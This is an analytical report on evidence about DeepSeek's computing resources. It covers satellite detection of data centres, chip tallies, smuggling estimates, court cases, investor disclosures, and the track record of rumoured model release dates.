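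A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence if the developer may be deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain, and it is not evidence that any developer has a hidden site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to looking for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

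### The reports about DeepSeek's campus

The campus that DeepSeek is reportedly planning in Ulanqab would be about a hundred times larger than the smallest site satellites can reliably find. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans, reported on 30 July 2026 that the company wanted about one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of capacity there. According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), DeepSeek would construct its own buildings and lease space from other companies. It hoped to have part of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The chips the campus would use were not yet known.

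Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, mainly to run its models for users, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on the chips, and that the chips would account for only part of the campus. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the plan when Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* was published.

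The best evidence for the location is DeepSeek's own job adverts. In April, three months before Bloomberg's first report, the company advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab managing a data centre project from start to finish, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that it later advertised for an operations and maintenance engineer there. These adverts don't depend on Bloomberg's sources, and a company in Hangzhou has little reason to recruit in Ulanqab unless it has or wants servers there. But a company with a 20 MW project could have placed the same adverts, so they don't support the figure of one gigawatt.

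*DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists the site as planned, with no public address. Such directories draw partly on news articles and vary in accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The entry may therefore be based on Bloomberg's report and not independently confirm it.

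It is unclear whether DeepSeek already has servers in the city. In August, Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) named it among companies that had built computing infrastructure there. In November, Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI* still described its campus as planned. Both could be right if DeepSeek already has a smaller site there.

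### Could DeepSeek power, buy and pay for 160,000 chips?

Cunningham roughly estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips, arranged in 42 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, would draw about 23 MW of power. Ten times as many chips would draw about 230 MW.

CloudMatrix 384 is an older system, so the 950DT chip may need a different amount of power. Epoch expects a new building at Horinger to hold about 76,000 of these chips and add 135 MW, or nearly 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, 160,000 chips would need about 284 MW.

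Both results are roughly a quarter of a gigawatt, which fits the report that the chips would take up only part of the campus. If the gigawatt includes cooling, about 700 MW might be left for the computers, and the chips would use 32% to 40% of that.

This test was easy to pass, because 50,000 or 400,000 chips would also have fitted. It would have exposed a gross error, such as an extra zero, but it only weakly supports the figure of 160,000. The agreement between Bloomberg's two reports is also weak support, because they may share sources.

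Huawei's supply is a harder test of the reported order. Outlook Business puts Huawei's expected 2026 output of the 950DT in the "low hundreds of thousands". If that means 200,000 to 300,000, DeepSeek's order would take between 53% and 80% of it, and other Chinese companies want Huawei's chips too. A year earlier, Huawei was aiming for only 100,000, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

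Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 chips for 2026 is for the 950PR, so the target does not show that the order is modest. Huawei cannot easily make more of the 950PR or the 950DT, because Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits its production, and each 950DT carries 144 GB of that memory.

If Liang's leaked transcript is right about the allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, an order ten times as large only a few months later is surprising. But DeepSeek has since raised billions of dollars, and the chips need not all arrive at once. Outlook Business reports that filling the order could take more than a year. Filling it by the end of 2026 is therefore very unlikely, but early 2028 looks feasible if Huawei's output grows.

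DeepSeek could probably pay for 160,000 chips. Epoch's rule of thumb is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the buildings, which puts the cost at $9 billion to $11 billion. DeepSeek had reportedly raised $15 billion by October. By the same rule, the full campus would cost at least $27 billion, so DeepSeek would need much more money or would have to lease a large part of the campus, as Bloomberg's sources said it would.

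Huawei rates the 950DT at about half the H100's speed in 8-bit calculations, so the order of 160,000 would match about 81,000 H100s, four times the total stock that Liang reportedly described in May.

### More than a hundred projects in one city

A gigawatt of new buildings would stand out less in Ulanqab than on empty grassland, because the city already has many building sites. Kiến Thức, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the city has signed 109 computing projects. Caixin Global counted 84 at the end of 2025, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan. In October 2026, a Xinhua report in Global Times said 22 were under construction in a single development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers.

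A satellite image of a new data centre in Ulanqab would therefore look much the same whether or not DeepSeek was planning one there. The image is very little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) unless something else connects the site to DeepSeek. If each of the 109 projects were equally likely to be DeepSeek's, the chance for any one of them would be below 1%.

The name on a building may not show whose chips are inside. CNN's reporters saw the names of Huawei, the video company Kuaishou and VNET on buildings, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. VNET provides data centres for other companies. DeepSeek reportedly plans to lease some computing capacity, so the chips it uses could be in a building that carries another company's name, and anyone relying on a photograph would attribute them to that company. The photograph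 also wouldn't show whether the chips were Huawei's or Nvidia's.

Electricity statistics could reveal the full campus but probably not the 160,000 chips. Data centres in Ulanqab used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and are expected to use 9 billion in 2026, according to the Xinhua report. AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would use 5.3 billion to 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a large part of any total the city published. The 160,000 chips would use 1.2 billion to 2 billion, excluding cooling, which would be hard to detect in a year when the city's data centre consumption is expected to grow by 4.7 billion.

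### What would confirm or refute the plan by early 2028

Journalists have looked closely at Ulanqab since the September report. Xinhua photographed VNET's buildings with a drone on 10 September, and CNN reported on its visit in October. In November, Al Jazeera's open-source unit published a satellite study of another campus, built by the energy company Envision. None of them identified a DeepSeek building.

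The lack of a sighting should lower belief in the plan only slightly. Observers weren't searching for DeepSeek's plot, whose address is not public, and an image of a newly cleared field doesn't show which company will build there. If there was a 10% chance that one of them would have noticed the project, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the odds that the plan is real fall by 10%.

A search that finds no construction will become more informative as the reported deadline approaches. Envision's campus took about 15 months to go from farmland to delivery of its first phase to customers, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. VNET's eastern buildings took about a year from land clearing to operation, and Epoch expects the western ones to take about two. Even at VNET's faster pace, a new building could be operating by the end of March 2028 only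 if builders cleared the land by about March 2027, which free satellite images are good enough to show. If outsiders knew the site and it was still untouched by then, the plan could stay on schedule only by using leased halls.

Analysts will probably need documents to find the site. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that in July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender papers and company disclosures to identify plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about 30 data centres in China's western deserts. Those papers showed what the builders intended, but not whether they could get the chips. If analysts found an approval or tender that named DeepSeek or a subsidiary, they would know which buildings to watch.

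Outsiders could then check the site's size. The first four buildings on VNET's campus average 55 MW, so 160,000 chips would fill four or five buildings of that size. Working fans on that many buildings would be good evidence that DeepSeek had the necessary power. But given Epoch's usual margin of error, a site built for anywhere from about 115,000 to 225,000 of these chips could produce the same estimate. To confirm that the chips were 950DTs, outsiders would need a tender, a delivery record or a statement from Huawei.

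An opening ceremony would be weaker evidence of usable capacity. Global Times reported that Envision's campus entered operation on 6 August, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. But Lebanon24 reports that customers received the first phase only in late October, and that it had about 200 megawatts, a tenth of the planned total.

DeepSeek's plan is hard to refute because its terms are loose. Even 20 MW running in a rented hall in early 2028 would count as opening "part" of the campus on time. It is therefore more useful to set thresholds in advance. At least 200 MW of working capacity that documents tie to DeepSeek by March 2028 would strongly support the July report and make the 160,000 chips plausible. If a thorough search that included leased buildings found less than 50 MW, that would mean DeepSeek had not installed anywhere near 160,000 chips by then. It would not show that Bloomberg's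 sources were wrong about the plan, because according to the September report, the timing depended on how fast Huawei could produce the chips.

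## Chip counts, company filings and smuggling prosecutions

Satellites can miss a few thousand accelerators in a rented hall, but analysts can estimate how many advanced chips exist from the published revenue of the few companies that design them. Subtracting the chips whose owners are known gives the most that a secretive developer could have.

### Counting chips from the factory outward

Epoch AI keeps a public tally of this kind. It estimates sales from chip makers' earnings and analysts' research, then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to named companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and the remaining 3.36 million to "other" owners, such as smaller cloud companies.

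These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. That fits a total of 20.2 million only if the total is also in H100-equivalents.

Epoch's tally can rule out only claims far larger than anyone has made, such as DeepSeek having bought two million H100-equivalents through official channels by the end of 2025, when the tally puts the total for all Chinese companies at 1.12 million. The 2,500 Blackwells that Unemployment Labs thinks may have trained V4-Pro come to about 5,750 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the Chinese total. Epoch does not break that total down by company, so it has no figure for DeepSeek.

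The tally lists chips under the companies that bought them openly, so a Blackwell chip later smuggled into China would probably still count under "other" owners rather than in the Chinese total. Moving 5,750 H100-equivalents out of the "other" category would shrink it by less than 0.2%.

In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in its chip tally. It had subtracted Oracle's chips incorrectly, which inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, over 170 times the size of DeepSeek's supposed Blackwell cluster. Epoch would have arrived at much the same remainder whether or not DeepSeek had the chips, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

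Koopmanschap and Barten use the remainder to set a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for as the limit. That is useful to governments that want to ban enormous secret clusters, but DeepSeek's alleged stock is far below the limit.

Analysts can also estimate China's total computing power from how much its AI services need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method to estimate a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if the country's chips are busy only 20% of the time. This range is too wide to test Epoch's figure of 1.12 million, because half or twice that number would also fit.

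### How many chips smugglers took to China

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential estimate of chip smuggling to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The figures come from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

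Separately, the CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and different sellers may be advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch blended the results of two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, discounts that count for false or failed cases, and scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells.

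The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% come from two cases: the American case involving the server maker Supermicro (141,000) and that of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under criminal investigation (111,000). Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch lists the difference of 50,000 as possibly diverted, though the missing chips may not be in China.

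Most of the uncertainty comes from guessing how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If they were 80% of all smuggled chips, the total would be about 190,000, but if they were only 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and uses a median of 25%. It based that estimate partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, though chip smugglers might be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

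ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's count of sellers also draws on the CNAS work. Because the three estimates are not independent, their rough agreement is weak corroboration.

Customs records are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since an exporter has to hide the true destination but a Chinese importer does not. Some of the gap could also be innocent, because trade figures often differ when one country records where goods were made and the other records where they were sent next, and because many servers contain no restricted chips.

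Documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These records name the recipients because public institutions in China publish their purchases, which DeepSeek, as a private company, does not do.

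If Epoch's median is right, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a developer with 20,000 H100-equivalents, the total in Liang's leaked transcript, matched the national mix, about 7,000 of them would be smuggled. But smuggled chips are probably spread unevenly, and nobody knows whether DeepSeek's share is more or less than a third.

The estimates are most useful for setting the base rate. Someone who thought DeepSeek was three times as likely to have rented its Blackwells as to have got them from smugglers might move closer to even odds after learning how big the illegal trade is. They should make this adjustment once, before weighing the reports about DeepSeek itself, and should also consider how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad, which neither CNAS nor Epoch counted. This adjustment is not circular, because Epoch's list of cases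 does not include the allegation about DeepSeek.

### Prosecutions in the United States

Court cases provide the best evidence that large-scale smuggling happens. The largest is the Supermicro case of March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

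Sun pleaded guilty in October, admitting that he conspired to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and that he obstructed justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive.

The $2.5 billion that news stories usually give as the size of the scheme is the value of all the servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports a narrower allegation, that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers the defendants arranged for this company to buy ended up in China, so Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did.

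Other American cases are smaller. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based smuggling operation (The Wire China, 2026). The case involved a company called Hao Global, and Epoch finds from a plea deal that the company's 1,776 H100s probably reached China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* mentions another case from March 2026, worth $170 million.

### The Singapore case and DeepSeek's name

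Singapore's main case is the one that newspapers most often connect to DeepSeek. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek became famous, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud over server purchases, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025) names DeepSeek in its headline, but the charges it reports concern other firms.

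The case has since grown to five people and six companies. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, the later charges allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia Group managers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The newspaper reports that Alan Wei, the group's former chief executive, and three of its companies are contesting all the charges.

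In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* adds that two companies linked to him bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million, and that their next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Main charges | Position in early December 2026 |
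|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | Export-control conspiracy, smuggling, fraud | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Smuggling | Plea deal |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | $390 million of servers | Fraud, money laundering | Pending |
| Shi and two companies, Singapore | 917 servers, bought from Aperia | Acquiring proceeds of crime | Pending |

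The two Singapore rows should not be added together, because Shi's companies allegedly bought their servers from Aperia.

The number of Nvidia chips in the Singapore case is also unclear. Epoch lists about 15,600 H100s, or exactly $25,000 of server value per chip, so it apparently calculated the number from the value of the servers. But the authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. Eight H100s would cost $200,000 at that price, while Shi's companies paid an average of about $110,000 per server, so many of the servers must have held fewer chips, cheaper ones or none.

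The charges also contain no claim that the servers reached China. They went from Singapore to Malaysia, and a Singapore minister said it was not clear whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Singapore does not have to enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors built the case on lies to suppliers. They can win it without showing who ended up with the servers.

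Coverage of the case mentioned DeepSeek because the United States was investigating whether the company had bought restricted chips through countries such as Singapore. The Business Times writes that the case came to light after that investigation, while The Straits Times attributes it to an anonymous tip-off. Both accounts could be true, but neither shows that DeepSeek bought the chips.

No charge reported in either country up to early December 2026 names DeepSeek as the recipient of smuggled chips. This is only slight evidence in the company's favour, because American prosecutors have to prove that a defendant sent chips to China without a licence but don't have to name the final customer.

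Sun's guilty plea therefore makes it much harder to dismiss large-scale smuggling of Blackwells as implausible, but it is little evidence that DeepSeek was among the buyers, because many Chinese companies wanted the chips.

### Records that Congress obtained

Although legislators can demand documents that a company would rather keep private, the House of Representatives' committee on China took the chip breakdown in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek from SemiAnalysis. The report therefore does not corroborate SemiAnalysis's estimate.

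The committee's later material is better evidence because it comes from Nvidia's own records. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited those records in a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). He wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support that improved R1. Nvidia had described the result as "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. It had also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to businesses as a product that would run on Nvidia hardware.

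Companies generally write such records for their own staff and customers, before they know a legislator will read them, so they have less reason to shape them for political effect. These records support Nvidia's public statement in June 2025 that DeepSeek used H800s. They also suggest that Nvidia knew more about DeepSeek's work than a chip maker would learn from sales alone.

The records are much weaker evidence on whether DeepSeek also had banned chips, because a company with smuggled H100s would have asked for help with its lawful H800s without mentioning the H100s. Readers also know the records mainly through passages that Moolenaar selected to argue that Nvidia had helped a Chinese company too much. He had a reason to quote any passage that raised doubts about DeepSeek's chips, so the absence of such passages from accounts of his letter is slight evidence that Nvidia didn't know of any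 banned ones.

### Disclosures to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business under rules that punish false statements. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and that Anthropic listed in the United States that autumn.

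Companies mostly disclose sums of money in their filings, because investors need to know what they spend and owe. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Outsiders cannot convert that figure into a number of chips without knowing prices, contract lengths and how much of the money pays for buildings and electricity.

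But the filing lists Anthropic's leasing commitments, which Epoch's tally leaves out because it assigns rented chips to the cloud companies that own them. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power, so in the tally one of the world's largest AI developers would seem to have hardly any chips. A similar list for DeepSeek would be just as useful, since renting is the main alternative to smuggling as an explanation for its Blackwell chips.

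The Hong Kong prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax are a closer comparison for DeepSeek than Anthropic's filing, because both companies also have to obtain computing power under American export controls. A prospectus usually reports research costs, dependence on suppliers and the risks from foreign restrictions.

### What a DeepSeek prospectus could settle

DeepSeek had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, the company's internal target in July was to complete a filing that year. In September, Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026) reported that the company had hired a securities firm to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies.

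Companies normally go through a period of supervised preparation before applying to list in mainland China. In September, DeepSeek had not yet signed the agreement for that stage, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). By November it was aiming to list in early 2027, but China's securities regulator had reportedly told banks informally to pause new listings.

For now, the only official filings are entries in China's company register, which cover ownership and capital but not chips. They show that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

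The register allows a small test of the press's unnamed sources. In July, these sources said DeepSeek was seeking new money at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, citing a company-data service, reports that DeepSeek eventually raised 105.5 billion yuan, after which it was worth 615.5 billion. Its value before the new money was therefore 510 billion, within 2% of the sources' figure. But dozens of investors knew the terms of that deal, whereas far fewer people would know about a secret chip purchase.

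World Journal reports that even the investors received limited information. Outsiders should learn more from a prospectus, because mainland rules normally require a company to list its largest suppliers, its main equipment and its dealings with related companies. Those dealings could show whether DeepSeek uses chips that High-Flyer owns, which might explain why Liang's total and SemiAnalysis's estimate are hard to reconcile.

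The accounts would also help check earlier estimates, since they normally cover three years. If the prospectus appears in 2027 and includes figures for the end of 2024, outsiders could see what DeepSeek's servers had cost by then. A total near $1.6 billion would strongly support SemiAnalysis's estimate, while a total of $100 million would mean that most of the chips in that estimate belonged to someone else or did not exist.

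A prospectus would be less likely to show how DeepSeek got its chips. The named supplier might be a Chinese dealer that bought from another dealer, and the accounts could list the equipment only as servers. Companies can also ask permission to leave out commercial or state secrets.

A general statement from DeepSeek that it had obeyed the law would not help much either. Epoch notes that selling chips restricted by the United States is not illegal within China, so DeepSeek could truthfully say it had complied with Chinese law even if it had bought smuggled Blackwells. Its statement would be real evidence against the smuggling claim only if it said it had never acquired chips in breach of American export controls.

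## Reported release dates, product plans and military use

Outsiders can check a predicted release date as soon as it passes, while they may wait years for documents about DeepSeek's chips. Journalists have reported many such dates since R1 made the company famous in January 2025. They have also reported on which chips DeepSeek would use next, whether it would design its own, and whether it helps the Chinese military.

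### R2, the model that never appeared

In February 2025 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was hurrying to release R2, the successor to R1. The full story, published in Dawn as *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), cites three people familiar with the company. Two of them said DeepSeek had planned the release for early May but now wanted it as early as possible.

Two weeks later the Chinese outlet Sina Technology cited a source who gave the release date as 17 March. DeepSeek called this "false news" the same day, according to Li's *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week* (2025). In August another rumour put the release between the 15th and the 30th. Gizmochina's *DeepSeek has no plans to launch its R2 model in August* (2025) reports that the rumour came from DeepSeek's own chatbot, which had suggested the dates to users. A chatbot learns from text collected months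 earlier and normally has no access to its maker's plans, so its answer was no better than a guess. A person close to the company denied the rumour within hours, and TechNode's *DeepSeek denies rumors of August launch for R2 AI model* (2025) presents this as a denial by DeepSeek.

DeepSeek quietly released V3.1, an update of V3, in that window, as Goldman (2025) reported on 21 August in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. The company went on to V4 without releasing anything called R2.

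Both denials were correct, and they deserved more weight than most corporate denials because a company that denies a true release date will look dishonest within days. Suppose DeepSeek had a 10% chance of denying a correct date and a 60% chance of denying a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is then one sixth, so a reader who had given the rumour a 20% chance of being true would lower that to 4%. A denial about smuggled chips doesn't carry the same risk, because the truth may never come out.

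### Precise figures from nowhere

In April 2025, rumoured specifications for DeepSeek's R2 model spread worldwide. NDTV's *China's DeepSeek Rumoured To Launch R2 Model, Here's What To Expect*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that R2 had 1.2 trillion parameters, was trained on 5.2 petabytes of data and cost 97.3% less than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ammon News' *China’s DeepSeek ups AI stakes as R2 rumours fly fast* added that R2 would arrive that week and that DeepSeek had trained it entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. TechPowerUp attributed much the same figures to an anonymous account on X.

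Merger rumours with more detail were more often true, but that pattern depends on a reporter having a source. None of these articles named anyone who had seen the model, and the details had already changed as people copied them. NDTV describes the 97.3% as a saving for customers, while TechPowerUp describes it as a saving on training. Ammon News gives prices of $0.70 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, although developers nearly always charge more for output. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so $0.27 would be 97.3% cheaper. GPT-4o input cost $2.50 per million tokens, so the same saving would require a price of about $0.07, which suggests that someone had probably dropped a zero.

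Other reported figures also looked doubtful. At about four bytes per token, the reported 5.2 petabytes of text would be 1.3 quadrillion tokens, nearly 90 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The number could refer to raw data before filtering, but the articles describe it as training data. TechPowerUp reported that DeepSeek was using 82% of its Ascend chips' theoretical speed. DeepSeek reached about 35% with V3 on Nvidia's H800s, and a specialist team that tuned V4 for a later Ascend chip in 2026 reached 34%.

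The claimed total speed, 512 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second), was not impressive either. V3's 2,048 H800s had together achieved about 700.

The rumour apparently got one thing right, that DeepSeek had tried to train on Huawei's chips, though the attempt seems to have gone badly. The rumour's author may have heard about the attempt or guessed an outcome that Chinese readers would enjoy.

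### Reports of a failed training run

The Financial Times reported on the attempt in August 2025, citing three sources. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), they said that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after R1 came out, but that persistent technical problems during R2's training made it return to Nvidia. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful run. The company kept Ascend chips for inference, which is less demanding, and the problems delayed R2's release, which had been planned for May.

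The Information had given a different reason in June. According to the Reuters summary in techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress*, Liang was not satisfied with the model. The summary describes the shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips as a problem for the cloud companies that would have to run R2 for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025), which summarizes the same article, instead attributed the delay itself to the shortage.

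The reports that Liang was dissatisfied and that a run failed could both be true, since a model from a troubled run would probably disappoint him. The sources may have known about different parts of the story.

In April 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr supported the account of a failure in a report translated by ChinaTalk. It said that DeepSeek had suffered a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, and that V4 was late partly because the company was moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend. One insider said that DeepSeek had to readapt to different chips at the time, and that Liang made demands his staff found hard to compromise on.

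36Kr probably had its own sources, because the internal disagreement does not appear in summaries of the earlier Financial Times story, though 36Kr's reporter and the insiders could have read that story. Its account is less specific than the Financial Times's about the failed run, which it places in the same period as the change of chips without quite saying that the run failed on Ascends. Together, the two reports make it likely that DeepSeek tried to train a large model on Huawei's chips in 2025 and gave up, at least for a while. How much of the delay this caused is much less certain.

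### V4 misses two dates and meets a third

By January 2026 journalists expected V4 around the Lunar New Year, in mid-February, but it was not released then. On 23 February Reuters wrote that the model could come as soon as the following week. The same story reported the official's claim that DeepSeek had trained it on Blackwells. In early April V4 was still "nowhere in sight", according to The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test Chinas AI ambitions*.

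The next prediction was correct. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* relayed a report by The Information, via Reuters, that V4 would come out in late April, and DeepSeek released it on April 24. The reported specifications were partly right. Gizchina gave about 1 trillion parameters, with 32 to 37 billion active for each token, and a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of 1 million tokens. NVIDIA lists V4-Pro with the same context window but 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

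### The scored record

It is too early to tell whether several later reports were accurate. In September 2026 The Information reported that Liang had told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of DeepSeek's biggest bets. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* adds that he expected Huawei's training chips by the first quarter of 2027, and that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion.

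The same article relays a calculation from Chinese media that training the 2-trillion-parameter model would take 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s or about 30,000 Ascend 950s. In the leaked transcript, Liang counted four Ascends to one Blackwell, and at that ratio the model would need 60,000 Ascends. The chip counts also mean little without the length of the training run, which the calculation leaves out.

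In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Wall Street Journal wrote that month that training was already under way. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* mentions industry talk of a start at the end of the year. These reports agree on the chip but not on whether training has started.

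| Date | Outlet | Claim | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Reuters | R2 planned for early May, perhaps sooner | No R2 |
| March 2025 | Sina Technology | R2 on 17 March | Wrong; DeepSeek denied it that day |
| April 2025 | Social media, then newspapers | R2 within days, trained only on Huawei chips | No R2 |
| June 2025 | The Information | R2 delayed because Liang was dissatisfied | Delay right, cause unconfirmed |
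| August 2025 | DeepSeek's chatbot | R2 between 15 and 30 August | Wrong; V3.1 came out |
| August 2025 | Financial Times | Training on Huawei chips failed; Nvidia for training, Huawei for inference | Failure supported by 36Kr; division of work broadly right |
| January 2026 | Various | V4 in mid-February | About nine weeks early |
| February 2026 | Reuters | V4 as soon as the following week | About seven weeks early |
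| February 2026 | Reuters | Huawei has V4 weeks before release | Fits Huawei's immediate support for V4 |
| February 2026 | US official, to Reuters | DeepSeek will say it trained V4 on Huawei chips | DeepSeek's paper made no such claim; Huawei claimed a part |
| April 2026 | The Information, via Reuters | V4 in late April, running on Huawei chips | Right |
| July 2026 | Reuters | DeepSeek is developing its own inference chip | Open |
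| September 2026 | The Information | Huawei training chips from the fourth quarter | Open |
| November 2026 | STAR Market Daily | V5 to train on Huawei chips | Open |

### Why direction was easier to report than dates

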